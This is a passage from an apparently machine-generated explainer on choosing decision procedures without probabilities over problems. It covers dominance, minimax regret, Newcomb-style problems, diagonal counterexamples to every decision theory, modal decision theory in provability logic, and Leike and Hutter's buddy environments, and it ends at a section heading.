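# Choosing a decision procedure without a trusted distribution over problems: dominance, worst-case guarantees and minimax regret

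## What does it mean to choose a decision procedure without probabilities over problems?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome depends on facts the agent does not know. Most of it concerns single choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella. A *decision procedure* is a rule that returns an action, or a probability of each action, for every decision problem that comes up. A doctor's rule for turning test results into treatments is a decision procedure, and so is a full theory of rational choice.

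The natural way to compare two procedures is by their average payoff over the problems they will be used on. This requires a probability for each problem, and often nobody has probabilities that others would accept. From the 1940s on, statisticians and economists developed criteria that don't need these probabilities, chiefly dominance, maximin and minimax regret.

All three criteria start from a table in which each row is a decision procedure, each column is a decision problem, and each entry is the procedure's payoff in that problem. The idea comes from the mathematician Abraham Wald, whose columns were "states of nature", the ways the world might be. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, explains that Wald's rows were already procedures. Each was a function that assigned an action to any data that might arrive, and Wald judged each function as a whole, before any data came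 in. The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), extended this idea by imagining a person's whole life as one decision to follow "some set of maxims envisaging all eventualities", though he admitted this was far-fetched.

In Wald's framework, nature does not respond to which row the statistician picks. In some decision problems, though, other parties respond to how the agent chooses, and then the best procedure may not select the best act.

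### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. In the version used in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), the predictor has been right in 99% of earlier cases.

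An agent who follows *causal decision theory* picks the act with the best effects. In Newcomb's problem, the choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever that box contains, so this agent takes both.

An agent who follows *evidential decision theory* picks the act that would be the best news. One-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, so this agent one-boxes.

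An agent who follows *updateless decision theory* asks which rule for choosing would do best on average, ignoring anything it has observed, and then acts on that rule. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxing rule leads the predictor to fill the box, so this agent one-boxes too. Functional decision theory (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) is updateless in this sense.

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. If both boxes are transparent, the evidential and updateless agents choose differently. The predictor now fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box on seeing the million. An agent who can see the money learns nothing about the boxes' contents from its own choice, so the evidential agent takes both boxes and averages $11,000, like the causal agent. The updateless agent still one-boxes and averages about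 $990,000.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats the disagreement over Newcomb's problem as one about what an experimenter should vary. If the experimenter varies the act while the contents of the boxes stay fixed, two-boxing always wins by $1,000. But if the decision theory varies and the prediction changes with it, one-boxing wins by a wide margin. Anyone who compares procedures as rows of a table is assuming the second experiment, and also that the procedure was in place when the predictor examined the agent. Greene argues that if the prediction was made before the agent was born, the comparison measures whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's decision theory.

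Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Sjölander defines a theory's performance as how well a whole population would do if an intervention, such as education, made everyone follow that theory. This is a good way to read an entry in the table.

A high entry need not show that the agent chose rationally. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* describes a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. A blue-eyed one-boxer gets rich but still gives up $1,000 each time. Wells thinks that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are in the same position, with some feature of the brain in place of eye colour. But when the table's rows are procedures, the two problems differ. Changing an agent's procedure changes the prediction in Newcomb's problem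 but doesn't change the agent's eye colour, so two-boxing has the higher entry in the eye-colour problem. Someone who agrees with Wells can accept every number in the table and still deny that they determine which choice is rational.

### Why the columns need weights

Yudkowsky and Soares support their theory by pointing out that it does better than causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, better than evidential decision theory in the smoking lesion problem (where a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer), and better than both in a problem where a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver expects to be paid later. These are only three of the problems on which the theories could be compared. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, points out that for almost any two theories, each does better on average than the other in some case, and he constructs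 a case in which evidential decision theory loses.

An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down" to an opponent, who has accurately predicted the agent's whole plan and tries to guess the result. After heads, Up pays 400 if the opponent guesses wrong and 40 if the opponent guesses right, while Down pays nothing, so the agent should say Up. After tails, Up pays 40 for a wrong guess and 28 for a right one, while Down pays 0 for a wrong guess and 44 for a right one. If the opponent predicted that the agent would say Up after tails, the expected payoff after tails is 34 for Up and 22 for Down. If the opponent predicted Down, it is 40 for Up and 44 for Down.

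The evidential agent considers only the two cases in which the prediction is right, compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down, and says Down. That reveals how the coin landed, and the agent averages 42. An agent who follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's version of causal decision theory adds up both cases, gets 74 for Up and 66 for Down, and says Up. The opponent learns nothing and has to guess at random, so the agent averages 127. An updateless agent choosing among the four possible plans would also say Up however the coin landed, since the other three plans average 42, 14 and 11.

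The table below puts these results side by side in thousands of dollars, on the assumption that one of Weatherson's units is worth $1,000.

| Procedure | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Coin game | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 1%, 1%, 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (Gallow's version) | 11 | 11 | 127 | 50 | 125 |
| Evidential | 990 | 11 | 42 | 348 | 51 |
| Updateless | 990 | 990 | 127 | 702 | 144 |

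The three problem columns do not rank the causal row against the evidential row, because each does better in one column and they tie in the third. Equal weights put the evidential row far ahead. The other weighting puts the causal row ahead by more than two to one, and would suit someone who thinks that rivals trying to read one's private information are common and that benefactors who fill boxes based on a prediction are very rare. Neither weighting is unreasonable. The causal row comes out ahead when the weight on Newcomb's problem is below about 9% of the weight on the coin game.

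The updateless row is at least as good as the other two in every column, so it comes out ahead under both weightings, but this holds only for these three columns. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) gives a method for constructing, for any decision theory, a problem in which that theory loses.

### Reasons to distrust the weights

An insurer can put weights on house fires because people have counted them, but nobody has kept a count of decision problems by type that would supply weights for the columns. Even a good record covers only the past. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) makes this criticism of machine learning, where researchers usually test a predictor on data held back from its training. The result applies to later use only if future cases resemble the held-back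 ones, and the researcher has to argue for that separately.

Nobody has faced certain decision problems, such as Newcomb's problem, so there is no record, even an unreliable one, from which to estimate their probabilities. A popular way to assign probabilities anyway is to apply Occam's razor and treat simpler possibilities as more probable. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and notes that in physics, biology and society simple parts combine into complex wholes. Manski accepts that simplicity is clearly useful for comparing algorithms by how much computation they need. That is a reason to prefer a procedure that needs less computation, but we can't use it to estimate the probability that the procedure will face one problem rather than another.

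Equal weights over problems depend on how one counts problems, and decision theories disagree about that. Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. The change makes no difference to a causal agent, who looks and takes both boxes as before. For an evidential agent, it is a new problem, because this agent knows that looking will lead it to take both boxes. With a 90% reliable predictor, it would pay up to $799,000 not to look, the difference between the $900,000 it expects from one-boxing and the $101,000 it expects from two-boxing.

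Small changes in payoffs raise the same problem. In Weatherson's game, the top prize of 400 doesn't affect the choice after tails, which is the only point where the two theories differ. Yet if the prize drops below 60, the evidential agent does better on average than Gallow's agent. So we have to decide whether the games with whole-number prizes from 400 to 411 count as one column or twelve. If they count as twelve, equal weights put the causal row ahead of the evidential row, even with Newcomb's problem still in the table.

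A well-known reply comes from the subjective view of probability, which Savage took from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. On this view, a person always has some degree of belief in each possibility, and their choices reveal it, so the weights exist and are that person's own. This may be enough for someone choosing a procedure for private use, but it helps much less when several people must agree on one procedure, or when someone must justify a procedure to others with different beliefs.

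### Three criteria without weights

One procedure *dominates* another if it never does worse in any column and does better in at least one. *Maximin* picks the procedure whose worst entry is highest. *Minimax regret* measures how far each entry falls short of a benchmark for its column and picks the procedure whose largest shortfall is smallest.

Manski (2019) calls respect for dominance close to universally accepted, but there is no clearly best way to choose among undominated procedures. The criteria are also meant for choices where the probabilities are unknown. Greene remarks that even someone who accepts minimax regret for such choices should not insist on it when the probabilities are known.

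Even without weights on the columns, someone has to judge which columns to include. Manski says that the set of states in Wald's theory is subjective, since it contains whatever the decision maker believes possible. Dominance needs nothing more, because each comparison stays inside one column. Maximin and minimax regret also need payoffs that are comparable across columns. Suppose we compare only the causal and evidential rows above and measure regret against the better of the two. The causal row's largest regret is 979, in Newcomb's problem, and the evidential row's is 85, in the coin game, so minimax regret favours the evidential row. If one of Weatherson's units were worth $12,000 instead of $1,000, the 85 would become 1,020 and minimax regret would favour the causal row.

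Regret also depends on the benchmark used. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer always has a regret of $1,000 and a two-boxer has none if the benchmark is the best act with the boxes as they stand. If the benchmark is the best procedure, the two-boxer's regret is $979,000.

### Wald and Savage

Wald proposed the minimax principle for statistics in 1939, and *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli 2011) traces its later history. Wald worked with losses, so "minimax", making the largest loss as small as possible, is the same idea as maximin for payoffs. By 1945 he was describing a statistical problem as a game against Nature. Since Nature's choice is unknown, he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature wanted to hurt the statistician, though he did not believe it did. His book *Statistical Decision Functions* came out in 1950.

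The statistician Herbert Robbins (1951), reviewing Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions*, was not persuaded by its division into two cases. Wald minimises the average loss when the prior distribution over the states is known, and the worst-case loss when it isn't. Robbins thought most statisticians are somewhere in between, with vague feelings about which states are likely. His example was estimating a coin's chance of heads. The minimax estimate has the same expected squared error whatever the chance is. With 10,000 tosses, its error is smaller than that of the ordinary estimate (the share of heads observed) only when the true chance is between about 0.43 and 0.57, and then by at most 2%. At a true chance of 0.1, its error is 2.7 times that of the ordinary estimate.

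Savage's 1951 paper began as a review of the same book. He distinguished two things that Wald had conflated: low income, and income lower than one could have had in that state. He thought that minimising the worst case of the first was unjustifiably pessimistic, since in some problems it leads a statistician to ignore the evidence, however much there is. Decision theorists now call the second quantity regret, and Dominitz and Manski credit the minimax-regret criterion to this paper. Savage defended the criterion by arguing that, if people with different beliefs must act together, it ensures that "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion shall be as small as possible".

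In 1961 Savage, who had earlier supported the minimax theory of statistics, called it an acknowledged failure. By then he was arguing for personal probabilities instead.

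## Why does every decision procedure lose on some problem?

In the table above, the updateless procedure did at least as well as the other two on all three problems. If some procedure did at least as well as every rival on all decision problems, nobody would need to weight the problems. Joar Skalse argues in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* that no such procedure exists. Skalse starts from an arbitrary decision theory, X, and uses X's verdict to construct a problem in which a rival earns more.

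The agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box, and may take one but not both. Whoever set up the boxes first worked out whether X permits taking the opaque box in this problem, then left that box empty if X permits it and put $2,000 inside if X forbids it. The agent knows all this.

| What X permits | Opaque box | Follower of X gets | Rival's choice | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
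| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | Opaque | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | Transparent | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $1,000 × (1 − p) on average, where p is the chance of taking the opaque box | Transparent | $1,000 |

The rival does the opposite of X in the first two cases. In the third, a follower of X who always takes the transparent box does as well as anyone. (Skalse describes a follower who always takes the opaque box and says that this box then holds $2,000, but under the rule above it is empty.) So if X permits either box, following X does not guarantee the best result. One could tighten X into a theory X+ that agrees with X elsewhere and requires the transparent box here. But then someone can fill the boxes according to what X+ recommends, and X+ loses.

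A decision procedure here returns a definite probability for each action, so it strictly loses in every case. If it never takes the opaque box, it leaves $2,000 there and earns $1,000 less than its rival. If it takes the box with some positive probability p, the box is empty and it earns $1,000 × p less on average.

Suppose X is evidential decision theory, and the agent knows it follows this theory. Taking the opaque box would prove that the theory permits taking it, and therefore that the box is empty. So the agent takes the transparent box and leaves $2,000 behind. A causal agent has more trouble, because it treats the contents of the boxes as already settled. If it concludes that its theory forbids taking the opaque box, it infers that the box is full and wants to take it. But if it concludes that its theory permits taking the box, it infers that the box is empty and no longer wants it.

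Skalse therefore has to assume that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one action. This excludes ratificationism, which permits only acts that still look best once the agent has decided on them, because some problems contain no such act. The argument applies to refined versions of ratificationism that always permit something.

### Earlier problems of the same kind

*Problematic Problems for TDT* (drnickbone, 2012), an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, used a construction similar to Skalse's against timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory. The boxes are those of Newcomb's problem. Before the agent enters, a truthful predictor simulates an agent who follows timeless decision theory and faces this same problem. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if the simulated agent takes one box.

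A timeless agent reasons that its choice must match the simulated agent's, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A causal agent knows that the simulated agent took one box, so it takes both and gets $1,001,000. The gap is small, but drnickbone notes that the sure $1,000 could be raised to any amount up to $1,000,000, which would give the causal agent up to twice as much as the timeless agent.

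In Skalse's problem, a procedure can keep its loss small by taking the opaque box very rarely. If it does so one time in a thousand, it loses only $1 on average. This strategy fails in a second problem, from drnickbone's post. There are ten boxes, and the agent may take only one. The predictor works out which box a timeless agent is least likely to take and puts $1,000,000 there, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie. The least likely of ten boxes has a probability of at most 10%, so a timeless agent has at most a 10% chance of getting the money. It does best by picking every box with equal probability, in which case the predictor puts the money in box 1. Any other agent can work this out and take box 1 for certain. With n boxes, the timeless agent's chance is at most 1 in n, and the same design can be used against any procedure whose probabilities the predictor can compute.

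*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) proves the same bound differently. The paper separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides. The predictor knows the belief-forming part's prior and data, so it can compute the probability the agent assigns to choosing each box. The predictor then puts the reward in the first box whose probability is at most 1/n, so the agent must assign probability at least 1 − 1/n to making a bad choice. The proof assumes that the agent gives every option some probability.

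In Hoang's problem, unlike drnickbone's, the payoff depends on the beliefs of the agent who is actually choosing, so two agents who take the same box may get different amounts. Hoang points out that the theorem does not apply to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. In Hutter's framework, the reward for an action cannot depend on how likely the agent thought it was to take that action.

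### Extensional problems

A theory is easy to make lose if the payoff can depend on which theory the agent follows. In drnickbone's "Discrimination" problem, the opaque box is empty if the agent runs timeless decision theory and holds $1,000,000 otherwise. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Fair problem class*, imagines someone who pays $10 to an agent that picks X over Y because X comes first in the alphabet, and nothing to an agent that picks X for any other reason. Losing such a problem doesn't show that a theory is defective, since anyone can write a version that punishes whichever theory they dislike.

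A decision problem is *extensional* if its payoff depends only on the action taken, not on how the agent reached it. Many writers call such problems "fair". Yudkowsky's definition of fairness is slightly wider because it lets payoffs depend on an agent's policies as well as its choices. It therefore includes the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the payoff depends on what the agent would do if it saw the million.

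Skalse's problem is extensional, unlike discrimination, where a timeless agent and an evidential agent can both take only the opaque box and receive different sums. In Skalse's problem, a follower of X and a follower of another theory who both take the opaque box find the same thing in it, and the person who fills the boxes does not need to know who will come in. The agent can also win, because anyone can take the better box, including a follower of X who disobeys X.

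Some problems designed against a predictable agent lack this last feature. Suppose the predictor simulates whichever agent is about to choose and puts the money in the box that agent will leave. Every predictable agent then gets nothing, so the problem can't be used to rank them.

Every agent in Skalse's problem faces identical boxes, so James Joyce's defense of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem does not apply. Joyce, a philosopher, argues that one-boxers get rich in Newcomb's problem because the predictor offers them better options, and that two-boxers do the best they can with the options they have. Skalse's problem also requires only computing what X permits, not predicting the agent. Skalse observes that this computation must be possible if anyone can follow X.

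One commenter on drnickbone's post called its first problem Discrimination in disguise, because the million depends on the agent's choice only for timeless agents, while everyone else finds a full box. Another replied that the problem is fair by Yudkowsky's definition but works like an unfair one. Both are right, because the definition bars payoffs that depend on the chooser's identity but allows payoffs that depend on a fixed theory, which the chooser may or may not share. drnickbone was open to a stricter definition of fairness that would exclude such problems, but did not have one.

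### The proof in provability logic

Both constructions have a circular step, because X's verdict depends on what is in the boxes, which depends on X's verdict. X may therefore have no verdict, just as the sentence "this sentence is false" has no truth value. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher in mathematical decision theory, removed this doubt for one large family of theories by writing them in provability logic.

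Provability logic, as *A primer on provability logic* explains, adds one symbol, □, to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". The formula □φ means that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves φ. In Fallenstein's formalisation, an agent is a list of sentences, one for each action. Exactly one sentence is true, and the agent takes the corresponding action. A universe is a similar list, with one sentence for each outcome, ordered from best to worst.

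A *modal decision problem*, P(a), is a universe with a slot for an agent. A *modal decision theory*, T(u), is an agent with a slot for a universe. Fallenstein adds the condition that T may mention the universe only inside the provability operator □, so the agent can reason about what the universe provably does but cannot run it. Otherwise, the universe and the agent would have to run each other in an endless loop.

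To place T in the problem P, we look for an agent A that satisfies

A ↔ T(P(A)).

A does exactly what T chooses in the universe that results from A's action. Such an A is a *fixed point*. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that a fixed point exists whenever the variable appears only inside □, and that any two fixed points are provably equivalent. So every modal decision theory takes exactly one action in every modal decision problem.

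Fallenstein then builds an "evil" problem for any given T, in three steps:

1. Let F(a, b) be a universe that compares two agents, a and b. It yields the best outcome if their actions differ and the second-best outcome if they are the same.
2. Find an agent B such that B ↔ T(F(B, B)). The theorem guarantees that there is one.
3. Fix B in the second place and leave the first place open. The evil problem is P(a) = F(a, B).

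To find out what T does in P, we need an agent A such that A ↔ T(P(A)). B meets this condition because P(B) is F(B, B). All agents that meet it are equivalent, so T takes the same action as B and gets the second-best outcome. A rival that ignores the universe, takes action 2 if B takes action 1, and takes action 1 otherwise gets the best outcome.

The formal definition of "extensional" is that provability logic proves

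(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

The evil problem gives the same outcome to any two agents that act alike, because its free variable, a, appears only in a plain comparison with B, outside any □. B was constructed from T and contains boxes, but it is a fixed sentence that doesn't depend on which agent faces the problem.

A problem can fail this condition by giving the best outcome only to agents for whom Peano arithmetic can prove that they take action 1. Suppose one agent always takes action 1, and another takes it if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Both take action 1, but Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the second agent takes action 1. The two agents act alike but get different outcomes. This resembles Yudkowsky's less formal example about the alphabet, where the payoff depends on how the agent came to its choice.

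### Do the two agents face the same problem?

Someone who wants to defend X can reply that X and its rival Y are not really facing the same problem. A follower of X who knows that it follows X will expect the opaque box to be empty if it takes it. A follower of Y has no reason to expect this. Skalse takes this reply seriously and distinguishes three senses in which two decision situations can be equivalent:

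- They are *physically* equivalent if they have the same states, actions, consequences and payoffs.
- They are *experientially* equivalent if the agents observe the same things before they choose.
- They are *epistemically* equivalent if the agents give the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

In Skalse's problem, followers of X and followers of Y are in physically and experientially equivalent situations, but not epistemically equivalent ones. Anyone who thinks two agents face the same problem only if their situations are epistemically equivalent can therefore deny that these followers do.

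Comparing decision theories only when the agents are in the same epistemic state can rule out Newcomb's problem. Suppose an evidential agent and a causal agent face it, and each knows its own theory. The evidential agent can predict that it will take one box and infer that the million is there, while the causal agent can infer that it is not. Their epistemic states differ, so the problem can compare the two theories only for agents who cannot predict their own choices. Skalse says only that this "may be seen as undesirable", but read literally, the requirement also rules out ordinary problems such as whether to carry an umbrella, because the agents have different beliefs about which theory they follow. A defender has to limit the requirement to beliefs that bear on the payoff, which allows the umbrella comparison but still rules out Newcomb's problem for agents who can predict their choices.

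Commenters on drnickbone's post also pointed out that every agent except a timeless one knows it is not the simulated agent, and that this knowledge is worth money. A variant in drnickbone's follow-up gives causal and timeless agents the same information. The predictor tosses a fair coin and simulates a causal agent after heads and a timeless agent after tails. As before, the opaque box gets $1,000,000 if the simulated agent takes one box. The simulated causal agent takes two boxes and the simulated timeless agent takes one, so the opaque box is full half the time. Real agents of both kinds can work this out, yet the causal agent averages $501,000 and the timeless agent $500,000.

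So the winner doesn't need private knowledge, but the two agents still disagree about what would happen if they acted differently. A timeless agent thinks that if it took both boxes, the simulated timeless agent would have done the same, and the box would be empty whichever way the coin fell. A defender who relies on this difference has to accept what it implies for Newcomb's problem.

### Can the loser have decided rightly?

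Another reply accepts that X earns less than Y but denies that this counts against X. Like Wells, Wolfgang Schwarz holds in *On Functional Decision Theory* that a rational agent can earn less than an irrational one in Newcomb's problem.

A good decision often earns less than a bad one would have. Skalse mentions lottery tickets, which are a bad purchase even when they win. But a ticket buyer doesn't know which ticket will win, whereas the agent in Skalse's problem knows the rule and X, which together determine what is in the opaque box. An agent that follows X therefore can't attribute its lower payoff to bad luck.

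A better defence is that X could not have given better advice. If X requires the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, whereas if it required the opaque box, they would get nothing. This defence is even stronger for the evil problem, where T gets the second-best outcome whatever it does, because its action always matches B's.

In the coin variant, an agent can finish ahead of its rival while earning far less than it could have. If both kinds of agent took one box, both would get $1,000,000. Whatever the other kind does, each kind earns $499,000 more on average by taking one box than by taking two. The causal agent takes two, which lowers its own average by $499,000 and the timeless agent's by $500,000, so it finishes $1,000 ahead.

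Skalse still sees a difficulty with this reply. Even if X is right to require the transparent box, we would hardly want to say that a follower of Y is wrong to take the opaque one and collect $2,000. The right choice in the same situation would then depend on which theory the chooser already follows. Skalse doesn't see how to spell this out and suspects that it amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

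Like Wells's argument about Newcomb's problem, the reply may show that X's followers are rational, but X's entry in the table is still lower than Y's.

### Does the rival win only by computing for longer?

To do the opposite of X, a rival seems to need to run X first and then take one more step, which X itself cannot do. On this view, X loses only because its rival has more computing time, as a chess program might lose to one on a faster machine. If X were given its rival's action and payoff, it could copy that action.

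This explains well why X can't reason its way to the better box, but it isn't true of every rival. If X permits only the transparent box, the rule "always take the opaque box" beats X without any computation. That rule would do badly on most other problems, but the argument only requires a rival that does better on this one.

Telling X about its rival also helps only if the boxes stay as they were, and not if the person filling them uses the verdict X gives after hearing the hint. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* formalizes the hint by proving that a certain updateless theory matches any given rival on an extensional problem if the theory can prove what the rival does and what payoff it gets, but a theory with that extra power has an evil problem of its own.

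Small changes to a theory run into the same difficulty. In the discussion under drnickbone's post, one commenter imagined two programs that use timeless decision theory, Alice and Bob, identical except for a code comment giving the program's name. If the predictor simulates Alice, Bob can notice the difference, conclude that it was not simulated, and take both boxes. But Bob still loses when the predictor simulates Bob, and drnickbone replied that slight variations of the problem leave no room for such strategies. Programs that treat such differences as important may also stop cooperating with near-copies of themselves, and that cooperation was one of the main attractions of timeless decision theory.

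### What the argument proves

For every decision procedure, there is an extensional problem in which some other procedure earns more. Fallenstein proves this for theories that can be written in provability logic. Skalse argues informally that it holds for any computable theory that always permits some action.

The problem on which a procedure loses depends on the procedure. Y beats X in the problem built from X, and some third procedure beats Y in the problem built from Y. The argument does not show that every procedure loses on the same problem, or that any rival is better than X overall. In the table, every row has at least one column in which another row is higher.

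The existence of such problems doesn't show how often they occur. drnickbone closed by asking whether powerful predictors are more likely to present agents with Newcomb's problem or with the problems that timeless agents lose. A procedure's average payoff depends on the answer. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer averages $979,000 more than a two-boxer. In its own version of Skalse's problem, the one-boxer earns at most $1,000 less than the best rival. At those stakes, the one-boxer stays ahead on average unless it faces its version of Skalse's problem more than 979 times as often as Newcomb's problem.

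Only someone with weights on the problems can use that defence. Dominance ignores how common each problem is, so one diagonal problem, however rare, stops X from dominating the rival that beats it there.

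## Can one procedure do at least as well as another on every problem?

A procedure is *never beaten* if no rival scores higher than it in any column of the table, that is, on any problem. The similar-sounding claim that it is *never dominated* is much weaker. It requires only that, against each rival, the procedure either ties in every column or scores higher in at least one.

The diagonal problems refute the first claim for every procedure, but they do not refute the second. On a large class of problems, however, no procedure is dominated, so requiring only that a procedure be undominated does not narrow the choice.

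### Buddy environments

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for agents that learn as they act. At each step, the agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a function from the history so far to the next action. Its value in an environment is the expected average of its rewards, weighted by step. The weights have a finite sum, so rewards in the distant future count for little. The problem class contains all computable environments, roughly those that a computer program could simulate.

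Suppose someone claims that a policy σ dominates a policy π. Leike and Hutter refute the claim by constructing one environment:

1. Since σ does better than π somewhere, the two must act differently at some point. So there is a history that both could reach and after which they take different actions, while some weight still lies ahead. Take the earliest such history and suppose the disagreement comes at step k.
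2. Let the environment replay the observations and rewards of that history for the first k − 1 steps, whatever the agent does. Both policies then arrive at step k having seen the same things.
3. If the agent takes π's action at step k, let the environment pay 1 at every step from then on. If the agent takes any other action, let it pay 0 forever.

The two policies collect the same rewards up to step k. After that, π gets everything and σ gets nothing. If γₜ is the weight on step t, π's lead is

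(γₖ + γₖ₊₁ + …) / (γ₁ + γ₂ + …),

the share of all the weight that falls on step k and later. So σ does worse than π here and doesn't dominate it. The argument works for any π and σ, so no policy dominates any other, and every policy is Pareto optimal.

The lead can be small. If the weights shrink by 10% at each step and the policies first disagree at step 11, π leads by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they first disagree at step 101, it leads by less than 0.00003. Dominance doesn't depend on the size of the lead, so either lead is enough.

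Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", because each one rewards a given policy and punishes a challenger. Unlike diagonal problems, they need no predictor. The program that runs a buddy environment only has to store one action and a finite list of observations and rewards. It doesn't use π, so the environment is computable even if π is not. Any agent that takes the right action at step k collects the reward. Leaving predictors and simulations out of the problem class therefore doesn't make dominance any more useful.

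Restricting the class to simple environments doesn't help much either. Leike and Hutter remark that their environment is a partially observable Markov decision process with finitely many states. The next state of such a system depends on its current state and the agent's action, and the agent sees only part of the state. A disagreement at step k needs only k + 2 states: one for each of the first k steps, one for the future with reward and one for the future without it.

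The punishment doesn't have to be permanent. An environment can give a reward of 1 only for π's action at step k, then give all policies the same rewards afterwards. If step k has positive weight, π still scores higher than a policy that acts differently at that step.

Suppose an agent can press a left or a right button at each step, and there are two possible environments. In one, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. In the other, the rewards are reversed. The policy "always press left" gets the highest possible value in the first environment, and any agent that tries the right button even once gets less there. So always pressing left is undominated, although a learner that tries both buttons and keeps to the better one loses at most one step's reward in either environment. Dominance could rule out always pressing left only if we already knew that the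 left button isn't the better one.

The theorem also removes an argument for Hutter's AIXI, which maximises its average reward under a distribution that gives every computable environment some positive probability. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher average, and no policy does. By the 2015 theorem, an agent that always presses left is also Pareto optimal, so this property is no reason to prefer AIXI.

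### What changes when the agent knows the problem

In Leike and Hutter's setting, the agent does not know in advance which environment it is in. The buddy environment of π looks exactly like the buddy environment of σ until step k, when the right action in one is the wrong action in the other, so no policy can do best in both.

Decision theorists usually assume that the agent has a true description of its problem. If the description of every problem in a class includes the correct payoff of each action, then no rule does better on any of those problems than "take the action with the highest payoff". This rule also dominates every rule that sometimes takes a worse action. Both results hold even in buddy environments, because an agent who reads the description of one will take the action it rewards.

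Many of the problems in the previous section fall between these two cases. For example, the description of Skalse's problem is true and complete, but it leaves the agent to work out what is in the boxes, and a follower of X can't reason its way to the better box. Fallenstein determined how much extra information an agent would need to do best on such problems, for the problems of provability logic.

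### The proof-searching agent

Fallenstein's result concerns *modal updateless decision theory*, a version of updateless decision theory that the mathematician Vladimir Slepnev wrote in provability logic. The actions have numbers, and so do the outcomes, from best to worst. The agent then searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic:

1. It starts with the best outcome and goes through the actions in order. For each one, it looks for a proof of the sentence "if I take this action, I get this outcome".
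2. As soon as it finds such a proof, it takes that action.
3. If there is no proof for any action, it moves on to the second-best outcome, then the third-best, and so on.
4. If it finds no proof at all, it takes action 1.

This is an idealised agent, because no computer program can always tell whether a sentence has a proof.

Like every modal decision theory, this one has an "evil" problem. In the simplest version, there are two actions and two outcomes, and the agent gets the better outcome only by acting differently from the fixed agent B. Peano arithmetic proves that an agent following the theory takes the same action as B, and so gets the worse outcome. If it also proved "if I take action 1, I get the better outcome", it would prove that the agent doesn't take action 1. But the agent would respond to that proof by taking action 1, and Peano arithmetic proves only truths, so no such proof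 exists. The same holds for action 2. The agent then searches for a proof that some action leads to the worse outcome, finds one for action 1, and takes action 1. Since B also takes action 1, action 2 would have led to the better outcome.

### Adding a true axiom

In an extensional problem, each action i leads to a single outcome, f(i), whoever takes it. In the example, f(1) is the worse outcome and f(2) is the better one. Peano arithmetic can't always prove that action i leads to f(i), even though it does, so Fallenstein adds as an axiom the statement φ that, for every action i, an agent who always takes i gets f(i). The agent then searches for proofs from Peano arithmetic and φ together.

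Fallenstein proves that, on any extensional problem, the version of the theory with that problem's φ gets the best outcome that any agent can get. The proof has four steps:

1. Let j\* be the best outcome that any action leads to, and let i\* be the first action that leads to it. Every agent takes some action i and gets f(i), so nobody gets anything better than j\*.
2. The agent can prove "if I take i\*, I get j\*". If it takes i\*, it acts just like an agent who always takes i\*. Because the problem is extensional, the two get the same outcome, and φ implies that this outcome is j\*.
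3. The search therefore stops at this sentence at the latest. Suppose it stops earlier, at a proof of "if I take i′, I get j′". The agent then takes i′. Since φ is true, everything that follows from it and Peano arithmetic is true too, so the agent really does get j′.
4. The search goes from the best outcome down, so j′ is at least as good as j\*. By step 1 it can't be better, so the agent gets j\* either way.

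In the two-action example, φ implies that action 2 leads to the better outcome. The agent with φ takes action 2 and wins, while B still does what the version without φ would do.

The proof uses extensionality twice, once to limit what any agent can get and once to show that the searching agent gets the same outcome as a constant agent. Without extensionality, the original version of the theory can miss the best outcome even on a simple problem. Suppose action 2 always gives the middle of three outcomes. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. An agent who always takes action 1 gets the best outcome. But the searching agent can prove that it would take action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proved that it doesn't. It infers that action 1 leads to the worst outcome, so it takes action 2 and gets the middle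 one.

### One kind of axiom for all problems

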